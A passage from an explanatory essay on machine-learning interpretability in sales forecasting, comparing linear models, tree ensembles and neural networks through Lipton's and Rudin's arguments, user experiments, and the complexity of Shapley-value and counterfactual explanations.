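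Bao and colleagues also found that large parts of these models contribute little. When they removed 28 percent of the attention heads and two feed-forward parts from TimesFM 2.5, its error on a benchmark of 144,000 series rose by about 6 percent. Removing 29 percent of Toto's heads raised its error by about 3.5 percent. This could make the models easier to explain, because fewer parts matter, but it also makes deletion experiments harder to interpret. If two parts do the same job, deleting either may have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither is important.

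Most of the features the autoencoders find are still unlabeled. Mishra could label only 17.2 percent of 49,152 internal features, and those labels are rough matches to artificial series. *TimeSAE*, which studies a large version of MOMENT, reports that its autoencoder reproduces 79 percent of the variation in the hidden numbers, so about a fifth is missing before any labeling begins. Liu and Xie's autoencoder reproduces PatchTST's forecasts almost exactly, but it needs more than 200 active internal features for each patch, and their case study examines twelve. PatchTST patches usually contain 16 values, so describing a patch this way probably takes more numbers than the patch itself contains.

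"Black box" is therefore still a fair description of the pretrained models. No manager could use these results to check next Saturday's forecast. But the models are black boxes because people don't yet know what most of the parts do, and this could change. Sun and colleagues' scheme doesn't allow for such a change, because it classifies models as black boxes for lacking a formula, and these models have always had one.

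### Networks that produce short formulas

A forecaster can look for a short formula from the start instead of explaining a finished network. Symbolic regression programs try many combinations of operations and keep formulas that are short and accurate. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, introduced in 2024, replace each weight with a curve learned during training, while the units only add their inputs. If a curve has a familiar shape, such as a parabola or a sine wave, people can replace it with the matching function.

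A very small network of this kind can reproduce the shop's sales. It first calculates

score = weekend + 2 × promotion

which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four kinds of day. A single curve then turns these scores into forecasts of 100, 120, 140 and 200. One formula for the curve is

forecast = 100 + 20 × score + (20 ÷ 3) × score × (score − 1) × (score − 2)

The expression is short and exact, and anyone can calculate it by hand or with a calculator, but nobody in the shop has a use for the score. It suggests that a promotion counts for twice as much as a weekend, although a promotion adds 40 sales on weekdays and 80 at weekends. A symbolic regression program could return either this formula or the original shop formula, since both fit the records perfectly. The manager would have to choose between them by judging which formula's terms mean something in the shop.

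## Two rival ways of sorting: by size, or into two classes

A regression, a decision tree and a network with three units can each reproduce the invented shop's four sales figures, and a manager can read any of them, but nobody can read a regression with 10,000 features, a tree with a hundred levels or a network with a billion parameters. Some researchers conclude that how well people can understand a function depends on its size and hardly at all on its kind. Others still divide functions by kind but see no use for a middle category, so they group tree ensembles with neural networks.

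### Three meanings of transparency

The case for sorting by size comes mainly from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which separates three properties that people often confuse when they call a model transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once, or at least work through every calculation for a forecast in a reasonable time. A model can meet the second standard without meeting the first. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, far too many to keep in mind, but each forecast needs only ten comparisons. A manager could work out next Saturday's forecast in a minute and still know very little about the tree.

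Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the shop formula, for example, the 40 in front of "promotion" is the extra sales on a weekday with a promotion. Lipton warns that these meanings can be fragile. In a regression that predicts flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

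Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Linear models have it because their training provably reaches a unique solution, and deep networks lack it.

A function can have one of these properties without the others:

| Function | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop formula from least squares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same formula with "score 17" instead of "promotion" | Yes | No | Yes |
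| Regression with 500 named features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three-unit shop network from gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No |

The three tests of Sun and colleagues overlap with Lipton's properties. Their test of whether an expression is simple enough to understand is close to his simulatability. His decomposability includes their input interpretability and part of their test for interpretable steps, but it also requires every parameter to have a meaning. Lipton has no equivalent of their test of whether a function has a mathematical expression, but this matters little because trained networks and tree ensembles both have one.

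Sun and colleagues disagree with Lipton most about the algorithm. They ask whether people can follow its steps, while Lipton asks whether people know where the steps will lead. Gradient descent is easy to follow, but nobody can be sure beforehand that it will find a good network. This uncertainty is a better reason to set networks apart than the claim that they have no formula. Random forests are harder to place. People can follow every step of the training, and it always finishes, but two runs on the same records usually produce different trees because the algorithm draws days and features at random.

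The regression with 500 features is a problem for the three-category view. Sun and colleagues name linear regression as an example of a fully interpretable function, but their tests would make this one partly interpretable. Like random forests in their account, it has an expression that is too long to understand directly and an algorithm with readable steps.

### Long regressions and compact networks

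Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People may disagree about how much time is "reasonable" for working through a model, but very large models exceed human abilities by any standard.

Rough arithmetic supports him. If a person needs ten seconds for each multiplication, a network with ten features and a single layer of 32 units requires 352 multiplications, or about an hour, while a regression with 10,000 features requires nearly 28 hours.

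However, after that hour the person would know the forecast but not how a promotion affects it, because the effect passes through all 32 units. In the regression, they could look up the promotion coefficient in a few seconds. Lipton's claim is therefore convincing for simulatability but much weaker for decomposability, where the kind of function still matters.

Lipton partly answers this. Networks often work with raw or lightly processed data, whereas linear models may need heavily processed features to forecast equally well. In his work with two colleagues on clinical records, linear models came close to recurrent networks only by using features that made them less decomposable, and a coefficient is not much use if nobody understands the feature it belongs to.

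Researchers can also make size part of the training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two, and recommends searching for the model with the lowest value of

share of wrong answers + λ × size

where size could be the number of rules and λ is the error a forecaster would accept to remove one rule. With λ at 0.01, a list of five rules that is wrong 10 percent of the time scores 0.15. A list of twenty rules that is wrong 6 percent of the time scores 0.26, so the algorithm prefers the shorter one. At 0.002, the scores are 0.11 and 0.10, and the longer list wins. The forecaster has to decide how much a short list is worth, but at least the decision is explicit.

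Size is less useful for comparing different kinds of function. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods and labelled each with one of Lipton's three properties. They measure interpretability by the number of terms in a linear model and the size of a decision tree, but hold that nobody can compare it objectively and consistently across classes of model. A tree with six leaves is easier to read than one with sixty, but it isn't clear whether a tree with twelve leaves is easier to read than a regression with twelve terms.

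### What people do with a small, open formula

If small models are easier to understand, people should use them better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Members of the public in the United States, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear regression.

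The researchers varied how they presented the regression. Some participants had a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same flats, with the same predictions for all but one flat, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, but on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with hidden coefficients. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied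 the model.

The last flat tested whether people would notice a mistake. It had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

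In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates of all the prices before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how much weight each person gave to its advice:

weight = change in the person's estimate / distance from the first estimate to the model's prediction

Someone who first guessed $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and then changed their guess to $1 million gave the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small open model and the large hidden one. This time, seeing the coefficients also didn't make people worse at correcting the mistakes.

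The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd flats. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the errors less than people who did not, but there was no significant difference between the two groups when the message was shown.

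These results support the size view on one point, since the smaller open formula was the easiest to simulate. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst in the first two experiments, at guessing the predictions and at estimating prices. But being able to simulate the model didn't lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested only linear regressions, so their results don't show whether people would use a small tree better than a small network.

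The team itself benefited from reading the formula. They saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the odd flats accordingly. This suggests that an open formula is more useful to someone checking the model for faults before it is used than to someone who sees it in passing while doing another task.

### Forecasters and shop planners

Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, ran a similar experiment on sales forecasts. About 230 online workers, chosen because they had management or sales roles or were students aiming for them, reviewed two-week Prophet forecasts for food products at Walmart. One group saw only the forecasts. A second group also saw the components that add up to each forecast. For one Memorial Day, for example, the screen showed a general level of 72, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5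 for Mondays and plus 43.1 for the holiday, giving a forecast of about 70. A third group could also change the components.

| What participants saw | Share of forecasts they changed | Error compared with Prophet alone | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Forecast and components | 78% | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Components they could change | 62% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

An error above 1 means people made the forecasts worse, which all three groups did on average. Showing the components reduced total adjustment but didn't significantly improve accuracy. Participants who could edit the components reported understanding the model least, although they had the most information about it. Feddersen suggests that the extra detail made them realise how much they didn't understand.

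Readable components had little chance to help in the experiment. Participants had no information that Prophet lacked, and they could earn money only by changing the forecasts, since the bonus depended on improving them. A shop manager who knows that a competitor is closing next week might benefit more from seeing what the forecast already includes. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a case study by Vössing and colleagues that supports this to some extent. Forecasters in the study became better at recognising when their own knowledge could improve a forecast, and otherwise left it alone.

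Professional planners can also be too confident about a model they can read. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with employees of a large fashion company who decide how many products to send to each store. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, the employees received recommendations from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

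When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the unreadable machine-learning model than from the simple average and made better decisions with it, although the two models performed about equally well. In interviews, DeStefano and colleagues found that employees made up stories about why the simple average had gone wrong and then overruled it. According to Brown, this led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. But the employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. Trust in those colleagues may explain part of the model's advantage, so a company that hid the formula of an untested model might not get the same result.

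### Tree ensembles among the black boxes

The other rival view sorts models into only two classes. In the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues grade eleven kinds of model on Lipton's three properties. Linear regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours and three other kinds can have all three properties and need no separate explanation. Tree ensembles, support vector machines and three kinds of neural network have none of the properties, so they need a separate explanation. According to the survey, combining trees loses every transparent property of a single tree.

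The best argument for this grading is that a manager who asks why a forecast is 200 can't find the answer by reading an ensemble's 500 trees, any more than by reading a network's weights. In both cases, an analyst has to run another program and show the manager its output, which may be the same kind of chart. Calling the ensemble "partly interpretable" would lead the manager to expect an explanation that the trees don't provide.

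The grades are less convincing. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. As a tree grows, it first loses simulatability and then decomposability, but it remains algorithmically transparent. The survey sorts single trees by size but ensembles by kind, without a clear reason for the difference. A single tree with 10,000 leaves would therefore keep some transparency, while the shop's two-tree forest, which a manager can work out by hand, would have none.

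They also define algorithmic transparency differently from Lipton, as understanding how a model gets from its inputs to an output. Belle and Papantonis use a similar definition and give the example of nearest neighbours, which has a clear procedure: it finds the most similar past cases and copies or averages their results. A random forest's procedure is also clear, and it too amounts to averaging similar past days. The forest is certainly harder to understand, because its measure of similarity is spread over hundreds of trees, while the nearest-neighbour measure is stated, but it is hard to see why the forest should fail this test.

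Belle and Papantonis repeat the low grades for tree ensembles, but they describe the usual division into transparent and opaque models as a convention. People call random forests and deep networks opaque partly because the versions in use are rarely small enough to read. Belle and Papantonis write that the distinction "is not binary", and that a network with no hidden layers could be simulatable.

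### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin gives a stronger reason for having two classes. Companies often train a black box and then explain it with a second, readable model that imitates it. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because if the second model gave the same answer as the black box for every possible input, it would be the same function, and the company could use it and throw the black box away. If the company still needs the black box, the two models must disagree on some inputs.

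An analyst at the shop might explain a perfectly accurate ensemble with the regression that leaves out the interaction, whose forecasts are off by 10 on every kind of day. Adding the interaction would remove the errors, but it would also make the ensemble unnecessary.

Rudin argues that if explanations are right 90 percent of the time, users can't fully rely on any of them, because they don't know which tenth are wrong. A model built to imitate another can also match its answers by using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that uses only those two could produce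 a similar pattern.

COMPAS also shows that a function can be a black box without being complex. Rudin counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. She believes from its documentation that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. Sun and colleagues' scheme does not account for secrecy, though a retailer that buys forecasts may be unable to read even a simple regression if the supplier keeps it secret.

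Rudin recommends readable models wherever a decision seriously affects people's lives. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the user of a black box must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the paper, such a rule would almost eliminate black boxes from high-stakes decisions. How burdensome the rules would be depends on whether Rudin is right that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy.

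She also has practical reasons for caring about size, which apply even if nobody tries to understand the model. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people enter each one wrongly 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one error. With a three-input model, only about 3 percent would.

Secret models can also fail without outsiders learning why. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter, whose machine-learning model classified the air as ideal for outdoor activities. Other models rated it as dangerous, and people reported ash on their cars. Most sales forecasts have much lower stakes, since a poor one usually means empty shelves or wasted food.

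### The value of partial understanding

Rudin's argument is sound for a second model that imitates the whole black box, but some explanations cover only a single forecast. For any one day, a computer can list the past days that a random forest averaged and the weight of each. It can also print the linear formula that a ReLU network follows for that day's inputs. Both accounts are exact but cover only that day's forecast, so the computer still needs the model to work out new ones for the next day. Many popular attribution methods are less exact, and researchers have to measure how faithful they are.

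An exact copy can also be too large to read. This was true of many of the single trees that Vidal and colleagues built to replace small forests, since a tree with hundreds of leaves is hardly more readable than the forest.

People who value partial understanding also point out that incomplete information is often useful. Belle and Papantonis write that feature importance scores may not fully explain a model but are a first step towards understanding its reasoning. Lipton observes that humans meet none of his three standards of transparency. Doctors can't describe how their brains reach a diagnosis, but they can point to similar cases, and their colleagues learn from that. He also warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading, especially when someone designs them to please the listener.

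It is possible to be certain of some facts about a tree ensemble without understanding all of it. Suppose a retailer wants to know whether its forecasts depend on customers' postcodes. A programmer can search all 500 trees for a condition that uses postcodes. If there is none, the forecasts do not use them directly. A similar search finds the highest discount at which any tree splits, beyond which larger discounts do not change the forecasts. In a typical neural network, every input has some non-zero weights, so such a search reveals very little.

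The best defence of a middle category is probably that partial understanding helps people debug a function, although this benefits programmers more than managers. An engineer who can rule out one cause of a bad forecast has gained something without understanding the whole function. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, to find and fix problems. A court that has to justify a prison sentence needs much more than that, and Rudin's two classes suit such a decision better.

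Even Rudin's two classes are not sharply separated. Rudin describes a spectrum of interpretable models, from those whose features people can understand jointly to those with only light restrictions, such as a rule that the forecast must rise when a certain feature rises. Programmers can restrict boosted trees in a similar way, for example so that a larger discount never lowers the sales forecast. An ensemble of 500 trees with this restriction would be at the lightly restricted end of Rudin's spectrum, even though nobody could read it as a whole.

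### White, grey and black boxes in engineering

Engineers also sort models into three groups, which they call white, grey and black boxes, but they use the colours for how much of a model comes from known physics. Suppose a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for every degree of difference between inside and outside. Keeping it at 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside requires

0.2 × (20 − 5) = 3 kilowatts

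If an engineer calculates the 0.2 from the walls and windows, the model is a white box. If physics provides the form of the equation and the engineer estimates the 0.2 from past heating records, it is a grey box. A model that learns the whole relationship from records, without any physics, is a black box.

The grey-box equation for the house is fully interpretable in Sun and colleagues' sense, and an engineer can check the physical meaning of its one parameter against the building's plans. The shop regression is just as easy to read, but many engineers would call it a black box because no physical law determines its form. A white-box simulation of an office tower may contain thousands of equations that nobody can follow as a whole. "Grey" and "partly interpretable" are therefore different properties. An energy company that asks for a grey-box forecast may get anything from one line of arithmetic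 to a program that only a computer can work through.

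## Explaining one forecast after the fact: how hard it is in each category

Nobody can read a large tree ensemble or a large neural network as a whole, but an analyst can run a separate program to explain one of its forecasts. A program can calculate an exact explanation almost at once for some functions, but for others no known program is sure to finish in a reasonable time. Several researchers use this difference to compare how interpretable models are. It is also a better way to judge whether tree ensembles belong between structural models and neural networks than checking whether their steps are readable.

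### Dividing a forecast among its features

The most popular explanation of this kind, usually called SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group has earned together. SHAP uses this rule to divide the difference between a forecast and a starting value among the features. Each feature's share is its Shapley value.

Take the invented shop's forecast of 200 for a promoted Saturday and start from a plain weekday, with a forecast of 100. The program switches on the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

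| Order | Promotion adds | Weekend adds |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion first | 40 | 60 |
| Weekend first | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

The promotion gets 60 and the weekend 40, which together make up the difference of 100. For n features, the general formula is

share of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of weight(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

weight(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

Here v(S) is the forecast when the function is given only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, each weight is one half.

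The calculation uses only forecasts, so the shop's full decision tree and its three-unit network receive the same shares as the formula. A company that replaces one with another therefore doesn't have to change its explanations. But the shares also hide differences that matter:

| Function | Plain weekday | Promotion's share | Weekend's share | Promoted weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop formula, full tree or three-unit network | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
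| Regression without interaction | 90 | 60 | 40 | 190 |
| Two-tree forest | 105 | 60 | 20 | 185 |
| Two boosted trees | 115 | 30 | 20 | 165 |

The regression without an interaction term gets exactly the same shares as the correct formula, so a manager who saw only the 60 and the 40 could not tell whether promotions work better at weekends. The 60 is also not a promotion's true effect on any kind of day.

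### What it means to leave a feature out

A function needs a value for every input, so the program must fill in values for the features it leaves out. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several conventions for doing this. Baseline Shapley values use one fixed reference case, like the plain weekday above. Interventional Shapley values average over replacements from past data, regardless of the known features. Conditional Shapley values average only over past cases that match the known features.

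The last two agree when the features are independent of each other, but in real records they rarely are. Suppose the shop promotes on every weekend day and never on a weekday, and its records contain equally many of both. The average forecast is 150. For a promoted Saturday, the shop formula gives:

| Convention | Forecast knowing only "promotion" | Forecast knowing only "weekend" | Promotion's share | Weekend's share |
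|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 170 | 160 | 30 | 20 |
| Conditional | 200 | 200 | 25 | 25 |

The interventional calculation includes forecasts for promoted weekdays, which this shop has never had. The conditional calculation avoids them, because in these records a promotion always means a weekend. But it would give the weekend half the credit even if the function didn't use the weekend input. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the function uses should probably prefer interventional values, despite the unrealistic forecasts.

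### How TreeSHAP uses the branches

A direct calculation needs a forecast for every possible set of features. Twenty features form 1,048,576 sets, and forecasting functions often have many more inputs because each past value of each feature can count separately. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains temperature forecasts that use 24 hourly values of 14 weather measurements. Those 336 inputs form 2^336 sets, a number with 102 digits.

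The TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact shares for trees without going through every set of features. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works by treating each leaf as a separate rule. When a split uses a feature whose value is not given, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training cases that took it.

In the shop's full tree, each leaf holds a quarter of the days. With nothing known, the leaf for promoted weekend days contributes 200 ÷ 4 = 50 to the average forecast of 140. Learning that the day has a promotion doubles this contribution to 100, and learning that it is at the weekend doubles it again. For a leaf that doesn't fit the day, the contribution drops to zero as soon as the program learns a feature that rules the leaf out. Averaging over both orders gives each leaf's part of the shares:

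| Leaf | Forecast | Part of promotion's share | Part of weekend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, weekend | 200 | 75 | 75 |
| Promotion, weekday | 140 | 17.5 | −52.5 |
| No promotion, weekend | 120 | −45 | 15 |
| No promotion, weekday | 100 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Total | | 35 | 25 |

These shares explain the difference between 200 and the average of 140. They are smaller than 60 and 40 because half of the days in the average already have a promotion and half fall on a weekend.

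This method saves so much computation because a leaf's rule involves only the features on the path to that leaf. A tree with ten levels has at most ten such features per leaf, however many inputs the model takes. Neighbouring leaves also share most of their path, so the algorithm can reuse earlier results. For an ensemble, it calculates the shares for each tree separately and adds them up.

To explain one forecast, the original TreeSHAP takes time proportional to the total number of leaves times the square of the trees' depth. Yu and colleagues reduce this to the number of leaves times the depth. For 500 trees, each with 1,000 leaves and ten levels, the original takes roughly 50 million steps and the faster version 5 million, both of which a computer can do quickly.

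A typical unit in a neural network combines all its inputs at once, and the network has no leaves to work through, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample. KernelSHAP, a common choice, works with any function, but Marzouk and colleagues note that its results have no formal guarantees.

Zhao and colleagues sample random orders of the features and pair each order with its reverse. For any two features, the first comes before the second in one order and after it in the other, so the pair splits their interaction exactly in half. A single pair is therefore enough for the shop formula. They prove it is also enough for any linear forecaster, even though they divide up the forecast's squared error instead of the forecast itself.

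Interactions among three features are harder to sample. Suppose a shop sells 30 extra units only when a discount, an advertisement and a weekend coincide. Each feature should get credit for 10 units. One order of the features and its reverse give 15 to each of the features at the two ends and nothing to the one in the middle, so the program needs more orders to approach an equal split. A network can contain many such interactions. With 32 pairs of orders and 336 inputs, a program must run the network 21,568 times for each stretch of data it explains. This is practical for one forecast from a small network, but explaining 100,000 products every night would take a retailer more than two billion runs.

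### Easy and hard problems

The lack of a fast method for networks might only mean that nobody has found one yet. To study whether one can exist, computer scientists look at how the work grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If the work grows with the square of the number of features, doubling the features quadruples the work. If each extra feature doubles the work instead, going from 20 features to 40 multiplies it by about a million.

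A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large family of well-known problems in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones where people can check a proposed solution quickly.

Barceló and colleagues studied models that give a yes-or-no answer, and asked how few inputs would have to change to flip it. Suppose the shop needs a second delivery van whenever the forecast is above 150. Only a promoted weekend day exceeds 150, so the van would be needed on a weekday without a promotion only if two features changed, and on a promoted weekday if one did.

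One way to explain a forecast is to find the fewest features that would have to change to reverse it. This is easy for a linear formula or a single tree. For a linear formula, the program ranks the features by how far changing each would move the total towards the threshold, then changes them in that order until the forecast reverses. For a tree, it checks every leaf with the opposite answer and counts how many features would have to change to reach it. For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete.

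Barceló and colleagues found that whether linear models or trees, the two standard examples of fully interpretable functions, are easier to explain depends on the question. The manager might want the smallest set of facts that settles the answer, such as "no promotion", which is enough to rule out the second van. Finding such a set takes polynomial time for linear models but is NP-complete for trees. Counting how many of the possible days need the van is easy for trees but hard for linear models.

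Tree ensembles do as badly as networks on the smallest change. Bassan and colleagues report that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles whose trees vote on the answer, and that it remains so even if every tree is very small. Limiting the number of trees does help. A program can then pick one leaf from each tree and check whether a single day could reach them all, so the number of combinations is

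leaves per tree ^ number of trees

Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations of leaves, which a computer can handle. Five hundred trees with six leaves each also have 3,000 leaves in total, but their number of combinations has 390 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees to people who care about explanations. Gradient boosting usually adds up many small trees instead.

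They also show that combining two linear models can make the problem hard. Suppose one model votes yes if a total is at least 1,000 and the other votes yes if it is at most 1,000. Both vote yes only when the total is exactly 1,000, and deciding whether some numbers from a list add up to an exact target is NP-complete. The voting causes the difficulty, because averaging two linear forecasts gives another linear forecast.

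Voting matters just as much for Shapley values. Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline and interventional values take polynomial time for linear regressions, single trees, and tree ensembles that add or average numbers. In such an ensemble, a feature's Shapley value is the sum or average of its values in the separate trees. If the trees vote instead, the problem is NP-hard. One tree's vote changes the result only when the others are almost evenly split, so the program can't treat each tree separately.

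For networks, their proof uses a committee whose members have different numbers of votes. Suppose three members have 5, 3 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 8. The first two can pass it together and neither can pass it without the other, so the third member never makes a difference and has a Shapley value of zero. With many members, it is very hard to find out whether a particular one ever matters. A network can imitate the committee with two ReLU units:

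ReLU(votes − 7) − ReLU(votes − 8)

This gives 1 for 8 or more votes and 0 for 7 or fewer. A program that could quickly calculate exact Shapley values for every network could therefore solve the committee problem. The published proofs cover networks that use a different nonlinear operation, the sigmoid, and recurrent ReLU networks that answer yes or no. The two-unit formula extends the argument to ordinary ReLU networks that forecast numbers.

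Conditional values remove most of these differences. When the features depend on each other, calculating conditional values exactly is NP-hard even for a single tree or a linear regression. The results so far are:

| What the analyst wants | Linear model | Single tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips a yes-or-no answer | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
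| Smallest set of facts that settles a yes-or-no answer | Easy | Hard | Harder still | Harder still |
| Baseline shares of a numerical forecast | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Conditional shares, with dependent features | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

### Which of these a forecaster needs

For tree ensembles, finding the smallest change that would alter a forecast is hard, as it is for networks, but dividing a numerical forecast into shares is easier, as it is for regression. Forecasters mostly want the shares, because a forecast is usually a number of units and a planner wants to know where those units come from. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example, in which a retailer asks why the sales forecast for 1 July is so much higher than average sales. A middle category makes sense for such purposes because an analyst can get exact baseline shares from a 500-tree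 ensemble but usually only estimates from a large network.

Forecasters sometimes need to know the smallest change in the inputs that would change the forecast in a particular way. For example, a warehouse manager may want to know the smallest change that would bring next week's forecast below the warehouse's capacity. Whether the forecast is below capacity is a yes-or-no question, and explaining the answer may be as hard for a large ensemble as for a neural network.

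All these results concern the worst case. They prove only that some networks are hard to explain, and the shop's three-unit network is trivial to explain. The committees are difficult only when the numbers of votes are very large, because a program can handle small whole numbers quickly. Bassan and colleagues prove something similar for linear models with small whole-number weights. An exact answer may not matter much, because a manager will order the same stock whether the promotion's share is 60 or 60.3.

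The bigger limitation is that an explanation can be easy to compute but hard for people to understand. Barceló and colleagues explicitly don't claim that computational complexity is the right notion of interpretability. TreeSHAP can calculate each input's exact share of a forecast from an ensemble that nobody can read, but a manager who sees those shares still won't know that promotions work better at weekends.

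### Explaining a stand-in

One way around the difficulty with networks is to train a tree ensemble, called a surrogate, to imitate the forecaster and then apply TreeSHAP to the surrogate. Raykar and colleagues do this for any forecasting method. They run the forecaster at many past dates, giving it only the data available by then. They then train XGBoost to predict the resulting forecasts from features with clear names, such as sales a year earlier, the highest sales of the past three weeks, or whether the date is a holiday.

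The method was tested on six forecasters and five datasets. Several of the forecasters are so simple that anyone can check the explanation. One just repeats the sales from 52 weeks earlier, and the explanation correctly identified that figure as the main reason for the forecast. But the surrogate poorly imitated some equally simple methods whose forecasts can be calculated by hand. On daily sales of jeans, it was off by an average of 12 percent for a six-day moving average and 16 percent for simple exponential smoothing.

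To measure faithfulness, Raykar and colleagues randomly rearranged the short-term ups and downs of each series and checked whether the forecast and the total of the shares changed together. The best average correlation among the six forecasters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.654 for explanations of single forecasts and 0.244 for explanations of the forecaster as a whole.

Even a high score would be weak evidence that the individual shares are right. SHAP shares always add up to the surrogate's forecast minus a constant, so for a single forecast this test mainly measures whether the surrogate's forecast moves with the original. A surrogate could assign the whole total to the wrong feature and still pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that some methods automatically pass tests of whether the shares add up to the right total, because of how they calculate the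 shares.

In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) tested their explanations of AutoGluon's forecasts against a known answer. AutoGluon is a program that automatically combines many kinds of forecaster. They took 70 series of daily sales, one for each department in each of ten Walmart stores, and added an artificial price effect, so that, for instance, raising a price from $10 to $11 lowered demand by 10 units. They then retrained their LightGBM surrogate on the altered data, compared the part of each forecast it attributed to price with the effect they had added, and found a correlation of 0.961.

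This is good evidence that TreeSHAP can recover a simple effect from a surrogate, but much weaker evidence that the surrogate relies on the same features as AutoGluon. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so shares that were all half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1, and a planner who used them would expect only half the real change in demand. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that they tested only one effect and that interactions remain unsolved.

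The surrogate also imitated AutoGluon less well on erratic series. By the study's measure, 66 of the 70 department series were more predictable than random noise, but only 496 of the 3,049 individual product series were. Retailers order individual products, so these explanations may be least reliable where planners would use them most. *NVExplain* (2026) likewise reports that its surrogate-based explanations did well on one electricity dataset but worse on exchange rates, illness and weather.

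Products with very different sales volumes cause another problem. One of Zhao and Ma's examples sells about 1,180 units a week and another about 12. If the starting value is the average over all products, the shares for the second product mainly explain why it sells so little, not why next week differs from last week. Zhao and Ma solve this by measuring each series relative to its own average and spread before training the surrogate.

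Rudin's objection applies to all of these methods, since a surrogate that matched the forecaster everywhere would make the forecaster unnecessary.

### Changing the inputs and watching the forecast

Perturbation methods need no surrogate. They change the forecaster's inputs and record how the forecast changes. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) raises or lowers one part of the past data by up to 10 percent and smooths the change over neighbouring values to keep it plausible. It then measures the effect on something a user cares about, such as the highest point of the forecast.

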